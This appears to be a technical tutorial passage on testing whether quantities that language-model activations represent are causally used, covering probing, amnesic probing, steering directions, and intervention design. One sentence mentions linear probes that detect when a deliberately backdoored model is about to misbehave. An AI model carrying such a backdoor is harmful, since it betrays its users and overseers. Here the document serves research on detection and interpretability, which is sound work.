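# Testing whether a quantity represented in a language model's activations is causally used: activation steering and the slope-one criterion

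## Why a readable quantity may not be a used one

Activation steering changes what a language model does by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it. People mostly use it to control a model, for instance to make it more or less likely to refuse a request, but it can also serve as an experiment. Suppose a model seems to represent some quantity, such as how uncertain it is about the next word. A researcher can shift the activations toward a different value of that quantity and check whether the output changes accordingly. This experiment matters because it is fairly easy to find a quantity inside a model, but much harder to show that the output depends on it.

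A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a series of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer and token position, the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the activation. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

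In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this as an equation in which the activation after a given layer equals the token's starting representation plus everything the layers have added so far. An early layer's contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, whether or not later layers use it. A vector that an experimenter adds at one layer also becomes part of the input to every later layer.

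A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. Much of the research assumes that moving activations along the right direction changes one represented quantity and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have also found quantities that lie along curves or spread over several interacting subspaces.

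Linear probes and steering both work with directions. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The researcher fits the weights on examples where the quantity's true value is known. Steering changes the activation *h* to *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a vector and *α* sets the strength of the change, and then lets the remaining layers run as usual.

### Represented and causally used

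A quantity is represented, or decodable, when a probe can predict it from the activations. It is causally used when the model's output depends on that representation during ordinary operation.

A toy model shows that a quantity can be readable without being used. The model copies a number *x* into two coordinates, *a* and *b*, but its output depends only on *a*. Adding 1 to *a* changes the output by 1. A probe on *b* predicts the output perfectly on both old and new data, even though adding 1 to *b* doesn't change the output.

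More data from ordinary inputs would not show which coordinate the output depends on, because *a* and *b* are equal on all of them. Any weighted sum of the two whose weights add up to 1 predicts the output without error, including the one that puts all its weight on *b*. To find out, someone has to make *a* and *b* differ.

In real models, a probe can succeed on an unused quantity for at least three reasons. One is that the quantity correlates with another that the probe detects instead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for part of speech, which may detect word frequency because common and rare words differ in their typical parts of speech. The probe would score well whether the model used frequency, part of speech, or neither.

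The quantity may also be a by-product that no later layer reads, like *b* in the toy model. The best early evidence comes from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data.

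Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on the past-tense network fell to about 63%, still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task, deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings. A probe detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks carried less of this information, so spare capacity is probably part of the explanation.

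The remaining reason is that a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, using the activations as little more than a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label in place of its part of speech and training the same kinds of probe on those labels. A probe can get the random labels right only by memorising words. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe was almost as accurate on parts of speech, but much less of its accuracy can be attributed to memorisation.

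That is a good argument for linear probes, which have become a common choice. But a linear probe can still read a quantity that is only a by-product. In the toy model, the probe on *b* is as simple as a probe can be and would pass any control task, even though the model doesn't use *b*.

### From probing to intervention

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probes on language representations back to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Over the next three years, others did the same with translation systems and sentence encoders. They used probes because nobody knew what these representations contained. According to Belinkov, early work largely assumed that the model used what the probe found.

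In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if a model uses a property, removing that property should make the model's predictions worse. They worked with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted from the activation the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this with a fresh probe each time, until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random.

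Before any deletion, BERT got about 94% of words right. Accuracy was this high because, in this version of the experiment, the word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
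| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT seems to use part of speech, because deleting it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Phrase starts look unused, since word prediction improved very slightly without them even though the probe had found them with 85% accuracy. Deleting dependency labels caused an enormous drop, but it meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which wrecks the model whichever dimensions are removed. Only the last few points of that drop can be attributed to dependency labels in particular.

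Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage (p = 0.871). Six is a small sample for concluding that there is no correlation, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a probe's ability to read a property does not imply that the model uses it.

Elazar and colleagues deleted the phrase-boundary information just before BERT's word-prediction step, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Their result therefore suggests only that BERT doesn't use the information from that point on. It also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 points for deleting random directions.

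At least one early intervention supported the probes. Belinkov discusses amnesic probing alongside a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations and found that the model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features a model uses, whereas Elazar and colleagues concluded that probes do not always do so. Both conclusions can hold because some readable properties affect the output and others don't, and a probe's score can't be used to tell which do.

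By late 2026 this point had become standard. Barez and colleagues call it the "Probe Causality Problem" and attribute it to correlated properties, information that later layers never use, and over-flexible probes. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of when a model's answer becomes readable during its step-by-step reasoning, states the distinction as "Decodability is a property of a reader". In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a gap between what is readable and what is used even within a single probe for truthfulness.

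A readable quantity is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect when a deliberately backdoored model is about to misbehave, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. But to explain the behaviour by the quantity the probe reads, or to change the behaviour through it, the model must also use that quantity.

### Three questions for an experiment

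It helps to distinguish three questions: whether a probe can read the quantity from the activations, whether an experimenter can change the output by changing the quantity, and whether the output depends on the quantity without intervention.

Steering along a probe's own weights assumes that a direction useful for reading a quantity is also useful for changing it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which compares when representations become readable with when steering them becomes effective, describes this as the assumption that a direction "good for reading is good for writing". *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared reading and steering across 72 combinations of task and model. In 3 of them the answer was readable but steering failed, and in 10 steering worked although the answer was not readable. The study tested readability with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output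 step to an intermediate activation, so a trained probe might have found something in a few of those 10. Even so, these mismatches explain why *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of risk-taking in language models, treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

Successful steering doesn't show that the model relies on the quantity in ordinary operation. Suppose the toy model has another coordinate, *c*, which is 0 on every ordinary input, and the output is *a* + *c*. Then *b* + *c* equals *x* on every ordinary input, so *x* can be read from it exactly. Adding 1 to both *b* and *c* raises the output by 1, so steering works too. But *b* has no effect on the output and *c* stays at 0 on ordinary inputs, so neither contributes to the ordinary output.

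Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered two models with function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected model components over prompts that demonstrate a task. When added to a prompt with scrambled demonstrations, the vectors pushed a Qwen model toward putting verbs in the past tense and a Llama model toward translating English into Spanish. But they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the change that correct demonstrations normally make to the activation at that point. Scaled down to the size of that change, they did very little. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at that layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying at that layer and all later ones. The vectors could control the answer, but they didn't do it by recreating the activation the model normally has there. Shih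 and colleagues picked these two cases because steering worked strongly in them, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is.

The other experiment illustrates what real use looks like. The experimenters fine-tuned a model to track a state through a series of moves and write the state down after each one. They then edited the activation at a written state so that it encoded a different state, without changing the visible text. On two versions of the task, the model's next prediction matched the result of applying the upcoming move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the experimenters swapped in a different move, the prediction changed accordingly. The later computation therefore applied the move to the edited state, so the edit did more than push the model toward a particular answer.

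Barez and colleagues point out that deleting information without changing the output does not prove that the model didn't use it, because the model may hold a second copy. Suppose the toy model's output were the larger of *a* and *b*. If *a* and *b* were equal, lowering either one alone would change nothing, even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

The main test discussed below comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), which found that a model's uncertainty about its next token was easy to decode but that steering the representation barely changed the output. The researcher first records activations along with the value of the quantity at each position, sorts the activations into bins by that value, and averages each bin to get its centroid. Then, while the model runs on a set of test texts, the researcher adds a multiple of the difference between one centroid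 and the overall mean to the activations, measures the output, and repeats this for every bin. The response slope is the slope of a straight line fitted to the output against the target value.

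## Finding the direction that carries the quantity

Before steering, the researcher has to decide which quantity to look for, at which token and layer, and what to count as its true value. Each choice changes the centroids, and therefore what the later steering tests.

### Which quantity, and where

"The model's uncertainty" could mean several things, and G. and Lindsey work with two basic measures. Entropy is the spread of the model's probabilities for the next token, −Σ *p* log *p*. It is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when the model gives two tokens equal probability and all others none. Surprise is −log *p* for the token that actually came, so an unlikely token has high surprise. Both are measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

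Each measure can refer to different positions. For the activation at "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris", the surprise of the incoming token is how unlikely "Paris" was, given the words before it. The entropy of the incoming token is how uncertain the model was just before "Paris". The entropy of the predicted token is how uncertain the model is about what follows "Paris". The two entropies can differ, since a model may be sure that "Paris" is coming but unsure what comes after it.

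When a model samples its own text, the expected surprise of each token equals the entropy of the distribution it came from, so sorting activations by surprise partly sorts them by entropy. One way to separate the two is to use excess surprise, which is surprise minus entropy.

The source of the text also matters. G. and Lindsey computed centroids for one chat model reading conversations in a fixed format, with the assistant's turns written either by that model or by a different one. The two sets of centroids lay in nearly perpendicular parts of activation space. A direction found on text from another source may therefore be the wrong one for text the model generated itself (on-policy text).

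The layer has to be late enough for the model to have computed the quantity and early enough for later layers to use it. The final layer is a poor choice for entropy. The model calculates its next-token probabilities directly from the activation there, so the entropy can always be recovered from it.

Researchers often search for a good location. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied how models represent facts such as a person's year of birth. They tried a range of layers and positions and chose the last token of the person's name, 30% of the way through the layers, because edits around there changed the answer most consistently. Picking a location by how well steering works there inflates the steering result unless the final test uses new data. Heinzerling and Inui made their choice using birth years in one model, then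 kept it for other properties and models.

### What to use as the label

The label is the value the researcher attaches to each activation. It can be a fact about the input, the model's own answer, or a property of its output distribution.

Heinzerling and Inui labelled each activation with the year the model gave when asked, rather than the true year. If a model wrongly gives 1905 for someone born in 1902, its activation presumably represents 1905, so labelling it 1902 would make the estimated direction less accurate. The true year would be the right label for other questions, such as whether the model represents the correct answer even when it gives a wrong one.

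Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) needed both kinds of label in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They gave language-model agents a one-line task and a list of three items, and the agent had to either act on an item or ask a clarifying question. They used one probe to predict whether the request was ambiguous, which is a fact about the input, and another to predict whether the agent would ask, which is the model's decision. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, so a researcher who used one label in place of the other would have steered the wrong quantity.

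A label may also capture something other than its name suggests. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for a direction for "unknown" by comparing questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts with questions that it got right at least once. Each of the three models they tested had declined to answer between 68% and 92% of its "unknown" questions. The resulting direction mainly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would get right, and had much less to do with confident mistakes.

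Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her". They measured it from the model's output distribution by averaging, for each verb, the model's relative preference between the two forms over many sentences. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and no human has to judge what the right value is.

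### Ways to find a direction

Suppose the researcher has recorded many activations *h*, each with a label *y*. G. and Lindsey used quantile bins, which contain equal numbers of activations. For a bin *k* with *n*ₖ activations, the centroid is

*c*ₖ = (1/*n*ₖ) Σ *h*

The displacement of centroid *c*ₖ from the overall mean *μ* is *d*ₖ = *c*ₖ − *μ*. Averaging largely cancels anything that varies independently of the quantity, but it leaves in anything that rises and falls with it. For example, if the model tends to be more uncertain near the start of a sentence, the high-entropy centroid will also reflect that position.

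Binning suits graded quantities because it doesn't assume that the activation moves in a straight line as the quantity increases. G. and Lindsey found that the centroids for each of their quantities formed an ordered curve, with much the same shape for 20 bins as for 40. More bins trace the curve in finer detail, but each centroid is noisier because it averages fewer activations.

Quantile bins can also be very unevenly spaced. On its own chat text, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats. Half the bins on such text would lie between 0 and 0.02 nats, and the other half would cover all higher values. Bins of equal width would be evenly spaced, but the high-entropy ones might contain very few activations.

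The difference of means is the simplest version of this approach, with only two groups:

*v* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average activations with and without some property. Their difference is a natural choice of direction for yes-or-no properties and is commonly used as a steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that these vectors steer better when the two groups of activations are further apart relative to the spread within them.

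To use a difference of means on a graded quantity, the researcher would have to split the data into high and low values, which discards the differences within each half. Also, the point halfway between the low and high means is a typical activation for a middling value only if the mean activations for the different values lie on a straight line. If they lie on an arc, the halfway point is off the curve, where the model's activations may rarely fall.

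Linear regression uses the full range of labels. Zhou and colleagues first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They kept 50 of these components, out of 5,120 dimensions, and rescaled each to have a variance of 1. Calling the rescaled coordinates *z*, they fitted

*ŷ* = *β*₀ + *β*·*z*

where *ŷ* is the predicted value. To change the prediction to a target *y*\*, they used the smallest sufficient change in these coordinates, Δ*z* = (*y*\* − *ŷ*)*β*/|*β*|², and then converted the result back into an ordinary activation. For verb bias they used beta regression, a variant that keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

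This method gives a single direction and a step size for each target value, which is convenient for a graded quantity. It assumes that the prediction, or a transformed version of it, changes linearly with the activation, and that the quantity shows up in the components that vary most. PCA ignores the labels, so it can discard a quantity that makes only a small difference to the activations.

Partial least squares avoids that problem by using the labels from the start. It finds the weighted sum of the activation's numbers that has the greatest covariance with *y*, subtracts what that sum accounts for, and repeats. With the activations as the rows of a matrix *X*, the method gives

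*T* = *XW*, *X* ≈ *TP*ᵀ, *y* ≈ *Tc*

where *W* holds the weights, *T* holds a few scores for each activation, *P* maps the scores back to activations, and *c* maps them to the label. Heinzerling and Inui's best fits for birth year in Llama 2 13B used 7 components and accounted for 91% of the variance in the model's answers. Across their properties and models, the best fits needed between 2 and 17 components, compared with the 50 to 100 that earlier work with PCA had used.

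Partial least squares also assumes a linear relationship, but it allows the quantity to occupy several directions. The researcher then has to decide which to steer. In Heinzerling and Inui's example of Karl Popper's birth year, steering the fifth component changed the answer more steadily than steering the first, so the component that predicts best isn't always the right choice.

### Why the best decoder can be the wrong direction to steer

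A probe's weights are another obvious candidate for a steering direction. A two-number activation shows what can go wrong. Let

*h*₁ = *q* + *n* and *h*₂ = *n*

where *q* is the quantity of interest and *n* is noise that is independent of *q* and averages zero. The best decoder subtracts the second number from the first, which gives *q* exactly. Its weights are (1, −1). Yet *h*₂ contains no information about *q* by itself. It gets a large weight only because it lets the decoder remove the noise from *h*₁.

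When *q* naturally rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0) on average. Centroids recover this shift because *n* averages zero in every bin.

Suppose a researcher steers along the decoder's weights far enough to raise the readout by 1. The step is (0.5, −0.5), the smallest in any direction that raises the readout by that much. Because *h*₂ is *n*, the step lowers the noise by 0.5 as well as raising *q* by 1. If the model's output depended on *h*₁ alone, a natural rise of 1 in *q* would raise the output by 1, but this step would raise it by only 0.5. If the output depended on *h*₂ alone, the step would change the output even though *h*₂ is unrelated to *q*.

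The example comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used it to warn against treating a decoder's weights as a map of where the brain processes something. A surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. They call the decoder's weights a filter, and the way the data change with the quantity a pattern. For a single linear decoder with weights *w*, the pattern is

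*a* = Σ*w* / Var(*w*·*h*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. In the example, this formula turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), however strong the noise is.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 measurement channels each, so they knew the true pattern. The patterns they calculated from decoders correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The decoders' raw weights correlated with it at only 0.44, which rose to 0.65 or 0.76 when the fitting procedure penalised large weights.

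Some of the methods above recover the pattern without a separate conversion. For two classes, the pattern of the standard linear discriminant is the difference of means. For ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each of the activation's numbers and the label. The first set of weights in partial least squares is proportional to the same covariance, as long as the researcher hasn't rescaled those numbers.

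Regression after PCA can also recover the pattern, because of the rescaling step. The rescaled components are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, so the filter and pattern coincide in those coordinates. In the two-number example, keeping both components, making the smallest change in the rescaled coordinates and converting back gives exactly (1, 0). Skipping the rescaling gives (0.5, −0.5). On real activations, the method with ordinary regression recovers the part of the pattern that lies within the retained components. With beta regression, it may not recover that part exactly.

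Sadeghi and Becker tested how much the distinction matters in language models. They built a series of directions running from a probe to the difference of means:

*v* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

Here Σ is the covariance within each class and *I* is the identity matrix. A small *λ* gives a direction that corrects heavily for correlated noise, while a very large *λ* gives the difference of means. These directions were tried for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, at strengths chosen so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

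In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading. The best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had a 27% to 56% stronger effect. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for reading and steering, that advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. Both concepts are yes-or-no, so the experiment only indirectly supports using centroids for a graded quantity.

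A better direction won't always produce an effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including probe weights and the difference of means, to make a model answer correctly more often. None consistently improved accuracy on new questions.

Patterns also have a weakness, because they include whatever normally accompanies the quantity. Suppose *n* is no longer independent of *q* but averages half of it. When *q* rises by 1, the centroid moves by (1.5, 0.5), so steering by this shift also raises *n* by 0.5. If the output depends on *n* and not on *q*, steering will still change it. Neither centroids nor decoder weights can fix this, because ordinary data don't show which of two correlated quantities the model uses.

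### Checking the readout

If a direction doesn't reliably carry the quantity, steering along it can't show whether the model uses the quantity. So the researcher should first check that the direction predicts the quantity from activations that weren't used to find it. When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, an ordinary linear regression can normally fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Heinzerling and Inui, for example, fitted each property on 1,000 people or places, while the activations in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 dimensions.

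The held-out examples also have to differ enough from those used for fitting. Zavattari and colleagues wrote their prompts in pairs, with the same instruction but different items, and kept both members of a pair on the same side of the split. Zhou and colleagues had 2,200 vectors but only 22 verbs, and every vector for a given verb had the same label. A regression on 50 components can give each of 22 verbs its own value without finding anything that verbs of similar bias share. Detecting this requires testing on verbs left out of the fit, not just on new vectors for the same verbs.

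Another check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure. Performance on held-out data should fall to chance. Shuffling also shows how far centroids would be from the overall mean by chance, and the real centroids should be much further away. With *n* independent activations in a bin, the shuffled distance is roughly 1/√*n* of the typical distance of a single activation from the mean, or about 3% for a bin of 1,000. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the true figure will usually be higher.

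Heinzerling and Inui also replaced the activations with random vectors, to check that their method wouldn't find structure in just any large set of numbers. It found no predictive directions in the random vectors, or when they shuffled the labels.

Zavattari and colleagues also used the layout of their prompts to check for bugs. The two prompts in a pair are identical up to the end of the instruction, so the model's activations there must be identical too. If a probe could predict from those activations whether the request was ambiguous, there had to be a bug.

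The most demanding check is to compare the probes with a baseline that uses only the prompt text. Zavattari and colleagues trained one on the words in the prompt and simple features such as the position of the right item and the number of similar ones. On their Qwen model, it predicted whether the agent would ask a question with a score of 0.93 to 0.99, while probes on the activations scored about 1.0. The probes' scores were therefore weak evidence that they had detected the model's decision, since they could have relied on much the same features of the prompt.

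A strong text baseline doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of its decision. The agents always chose their most likely next token, so the prompt determined what they did, and a good enough baseline would have predicted it perfectly. For entropy, a comparable baseline might use the last few tokens and the position in the text, since the next token is easier to predict after some words than after others. Zavattari and colleagues concluded that the probe scores proved little, and based their claims about the decision on steering instead.

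## Moving the activation to a chosen value

Once the researcher has a direction and a readout that works on new data, they can begin steering. There are four common ways to choose the new activation *h*′, and they test different things.

### Four interventions

The mildest option is to shift the activation by part of a centroid's displacement from the mean. For a target bin *k*, this gives

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*c*ₖ − *μ*)

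where *f* is the steering fraction. G. and Lindsey used this method. A shift keeps the context's own starting value, so if the model is more uncertain in one text than in another, its represented uncertainty should still be higher there after the same shift. The test is whether the output changes when the quantity changes by a known amount.

The researcher can instead set the quantity to a target value *y*\*. If the readout is *ŷ* = *b* + *w*·*h*, the smallest sufficient edit has the same form as the one Zhou and colleagues used:

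*h*′ = *h* + (*y*\* − *ŷ*)*w*/|*w*|²

The farther a context's value is from the target, the larger the edit, and a context already at the target gets none. Setting the activation this way tests whether the output takes the value that corresponds to the target, regardless of the context's original value. For example, Zhou and colleagues set every verb to the same bias. If the model uses verb bias, its later choices should then no longer differ between verbs.

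Since a readout's weights can be a poor direction to steer, the researcher can also use the readout only to decide how far to go, and move along a centroid's displacement *d*:

*h*′ = *h* + [(*y*\* − *ŷ*)/(*w*·*d*)]*d*

A more drastic option is to replace the whole activation, either with a centroid or with the activation from another text. This changes everything represented at that point, so the researcher can't attribute a change in the output to one quantity. Replacement is more informative when it has no effect. If substituting an entire activation from a high-entropy text doesn't change the output, then shifting one quantity within the activation probably won't either, unless the shift is unnaturally large.

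Ablation removes a direction's contribution:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*

where *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1. It tests whether the output needs the information along that direction. It can't give a response slope, because every context ends up with the same value. Zhou and colleagues describe erasing and setting as complementary: erasing a quantity tests whether it is necessary, and setting it tests whether the output responds predictably.

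### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The overall mean is (6, 8), where the average entropy is 1 nat, and the centroid of the 2-nat bin is (9, 12). The displacement is therefore (3, 4), which has length 5, and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The readout is

*ŷ* = (*v*·*h*)/5 − 1

which gives 1 nat at the mean and 2 nats at the centroid. Now take a text whose activation is (4, 12). Here *v*·*h* = 12, so the readout is 1.4 nats.

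| Intervention | Calculation | New activation | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift toward the 2-nat bin, *f* = 1 | (4, 12) + (3, 4) | (7, 16) | 2.4 nats |
| Shift toward the 2-nat bin, *f* = 0.5 | (4, 12) + (1.5, 2) | (5.5, 14) | 1.9 nats |
| Set to 2 nats | (4, 12) + 0.6 × (3, 4) | (5.8, 14.4) | 2.0 nats |
| Ablate to zero | (4, 12) − 12 × (0.6, 0.8) | (−3.2, 2.4) | −1.0 nats |
| Ablate to the mean | (4, 12) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.8, 10.4) | 1.0 nats |

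The full shift ends at 2.4 nats rather than 2 because the text started 0.4 nats above the mean. Ablating to zero gives an entropy of −1 nat, which is impossible. If the model's output then got worse, the cause might be the strange activation rather than the missing information. The last row removes only the activation's deviation from the mean, *v*·(*h* − *μ*), which is usually safer.

All five edits leave the part of the activation perpendicular to *v* unchanged. That part is (−3.2, 2.4), and in a real model it would contain nearly everything else about the text. Replacing the activation with the centroid (9, 12) would also give a readout of 2 nats but would delete the perpendicular part.

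### How strongly to steer

A steering fraction, *f*, expresses the steering strength in terms of the represented quantity. When *f* = 1, the shift equals the average activation in the target bin minus the average activation overall. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, also takes the scale from the data by using each difference between average activations as a steering vector without rescaling it.

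The alternative ties the strength to the size of the activations. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which steers emotion in a speech model, scales each vector by the median length of the activations at its layer. A given strength then moves the activations by the same relative amount at every layer. This makes layers easier to compare, but the researcher no longer knows how many nats the change represents, so the method can't directly give a slope in nats per nat.

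Large pushes can also damage the model's output in ways unrelated to the quantity. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested seven models on four sets of concepts. Probes given only the activation's direction did about as well as probes given the full activation, while probes given only its length were near chance. Length still affected stability, however. At high steering strengths, allowing a modest increase in length lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8.

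The right steering strength also varies between activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that natural activations sit in regions where later layers compress small differences, separated by boundaries where those layers magnify them. A push that stops short of a boundary may have little effect, and one that is too large may overshoot the next region.

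One experiment steered Llama 3.1 8B from English toward Chinese, using the difference between the two languages' centroids at layer 16. On English Wikipedia, the unscaled difference made the most likely next token Chinese 59% of the time. Tuning one strength for all tokens raised this to 68%, and choosing a strength for each token, so that the activation landed inside the neighbouring region, raised it to 69%. On other web text, the figures were 59%, 75% and 78%. Most of the improvement on both datasets therefore came from tuning a single strength.

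Tuning the fraction *f* makes sense for control, but it would spoil a slope measurement. If the output responds roughly in proportion to the push, the researcher can get almost any slope by increasing *f* without changing the target values on the horizontal axis. The researcher should therefore fix *f* in advance or correct the slope for it.

### Which token, and how many layers

The researcher should steer the activation at a token where the model represents the quantity. For example, the model makes its next prediction at the last token read so far, so a researcher studying the entropy of that prediction would normally steer that token and measure the prediction made there. If the researcher steers an earlier token, the change can reach later positions only through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens.

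Steering every token is common when the aim is control. It also strengthens the intervention, because each prediction depends on the shifted activations of earlier tokens as well as its own. Steering one token more strongly can sometimes have the same effect. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token position of its reply toward refusal, and the model refused to answer. This was one example, not a systematic comparison, but it shows that a single edit can affect the output well beyond its own token.

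If a steered model writes its own continuation, the words it writes also affect later entropies. G. and Lindsey avoided this in their entropy test by having the model read fixed text.

The number of layers matters even more for the dose, because shifts can add up in the residual stream. Suppose the researcher adds a shift of size *a* at three successive layers, and that a share *ρ* of any shift survives each layer. By the third addition, the coordinate has moved by

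*a*(1 + *ρ* + *ρ*²)

If the shift survives completely, *ρ* = 1 and the total is 3*a*. If half of it survives each layer, the total is 1.75*a*. Shifts don't accumulate this way when each edit sets the coordinate to a target, because if the first edit persists, the second changes nothing.

Some evidence suggests that shifts don't persist completely. Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations into a model and found that later layers gradually treated them more like natural ones. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers at several successive layers so that the residual stream can't drift back toward its original path between interventions. Relying on one layer is also risky because the effect may depend on what happens at many layers together, as Shih and colleagues' copying experiment showed.

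A nominal steering fraction is hard to interpret when the shift is applied at many layers, because the total depends on how much of each shift persists. G. and Lindsey used *f* = 1.5 at layers 4 to 20 to steer entropy, and *f* = 0.5 at layers 0 to 39 to steer surprise. If every shift persisted in full and the displacement were the same at every layer, the totals would be 25.5 and 20 times that displacement. If half of each shift survived each layer, they would be about 3 and 1 times. The total is larger in the entropy test under either assumption, and in both tests it is at least about twice the nominal fraction.

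The displacements probably weren't the same at every layer. G. and Lindsey found that the centroids form similar shapes over long ranges of layers, but their measure of similarity ignores rotation. Curves at two layers can therefore have the same shape but point in different directions, and shifts added at those layers then wouldn't simply add up. The best solution is to apply the last steered layer's readout after steering there and record how far the quantity has actually moved.

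### When the values lie on a curve

All the additive formulas so far move the activation in a straight line. The centroids of a graded quantity often form a curve, and the straight path can leave it. Suppose the centroids for low, middle and high values are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight path from low to high passes through (0, 1), but the model's activations for middle values lie around (0, 0).

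Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts asked for simple sums with weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at the prompt's last token in layer 28 of 32. These averages formed loops for weekdays and months, and open curves for letters and ages.

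They fitted a smooth curve through each set of centroids. For each task, they chose up to 50 pairs of values and steered from one value to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, averaging the output over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that weren't next to each other, and near the middle of the line, tokens outside the task sometimes had more probability than any single value within it.

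To score how natural these outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve to the probabilities the model gives without steering. At each step they measured the distance from the steered output to the nearest point on that curve:

distance = −log Σ √(*pq*)

where *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities. The sum inside the logarithm is their overlap, which is 1 when they are identical. Adding up the distances over all 50 steps gives the score, and lower scores are more natural.

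| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

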